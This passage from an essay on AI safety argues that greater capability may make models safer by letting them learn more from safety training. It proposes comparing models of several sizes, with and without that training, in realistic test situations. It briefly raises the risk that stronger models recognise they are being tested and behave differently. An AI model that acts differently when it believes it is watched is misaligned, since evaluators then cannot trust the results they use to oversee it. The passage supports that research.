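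Intelligence could also help indirectly, by allowing a model to learn more from the same safety training. This would be the case if training reduced the stronger model's misconduct to 1 per cent instead of 8. Greater capability would then make AI safer, but only where developers had provided that training. This effect could explain why Anthropic's most capable models often score best, although the company may also train them more carefully.

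Researchers could fill in the table with real figures by giving models of several sizes the same safety training, comparing them with versions that had none, and testing them all in situations unlike any they had trained on. Developers could do this with their own unreleased models. They would need to record how often lapses occurred and how much damage each would have done. They would also need to make the situations realistic enough that the stronger models were no more likely than the weaker ones to recognise a test.
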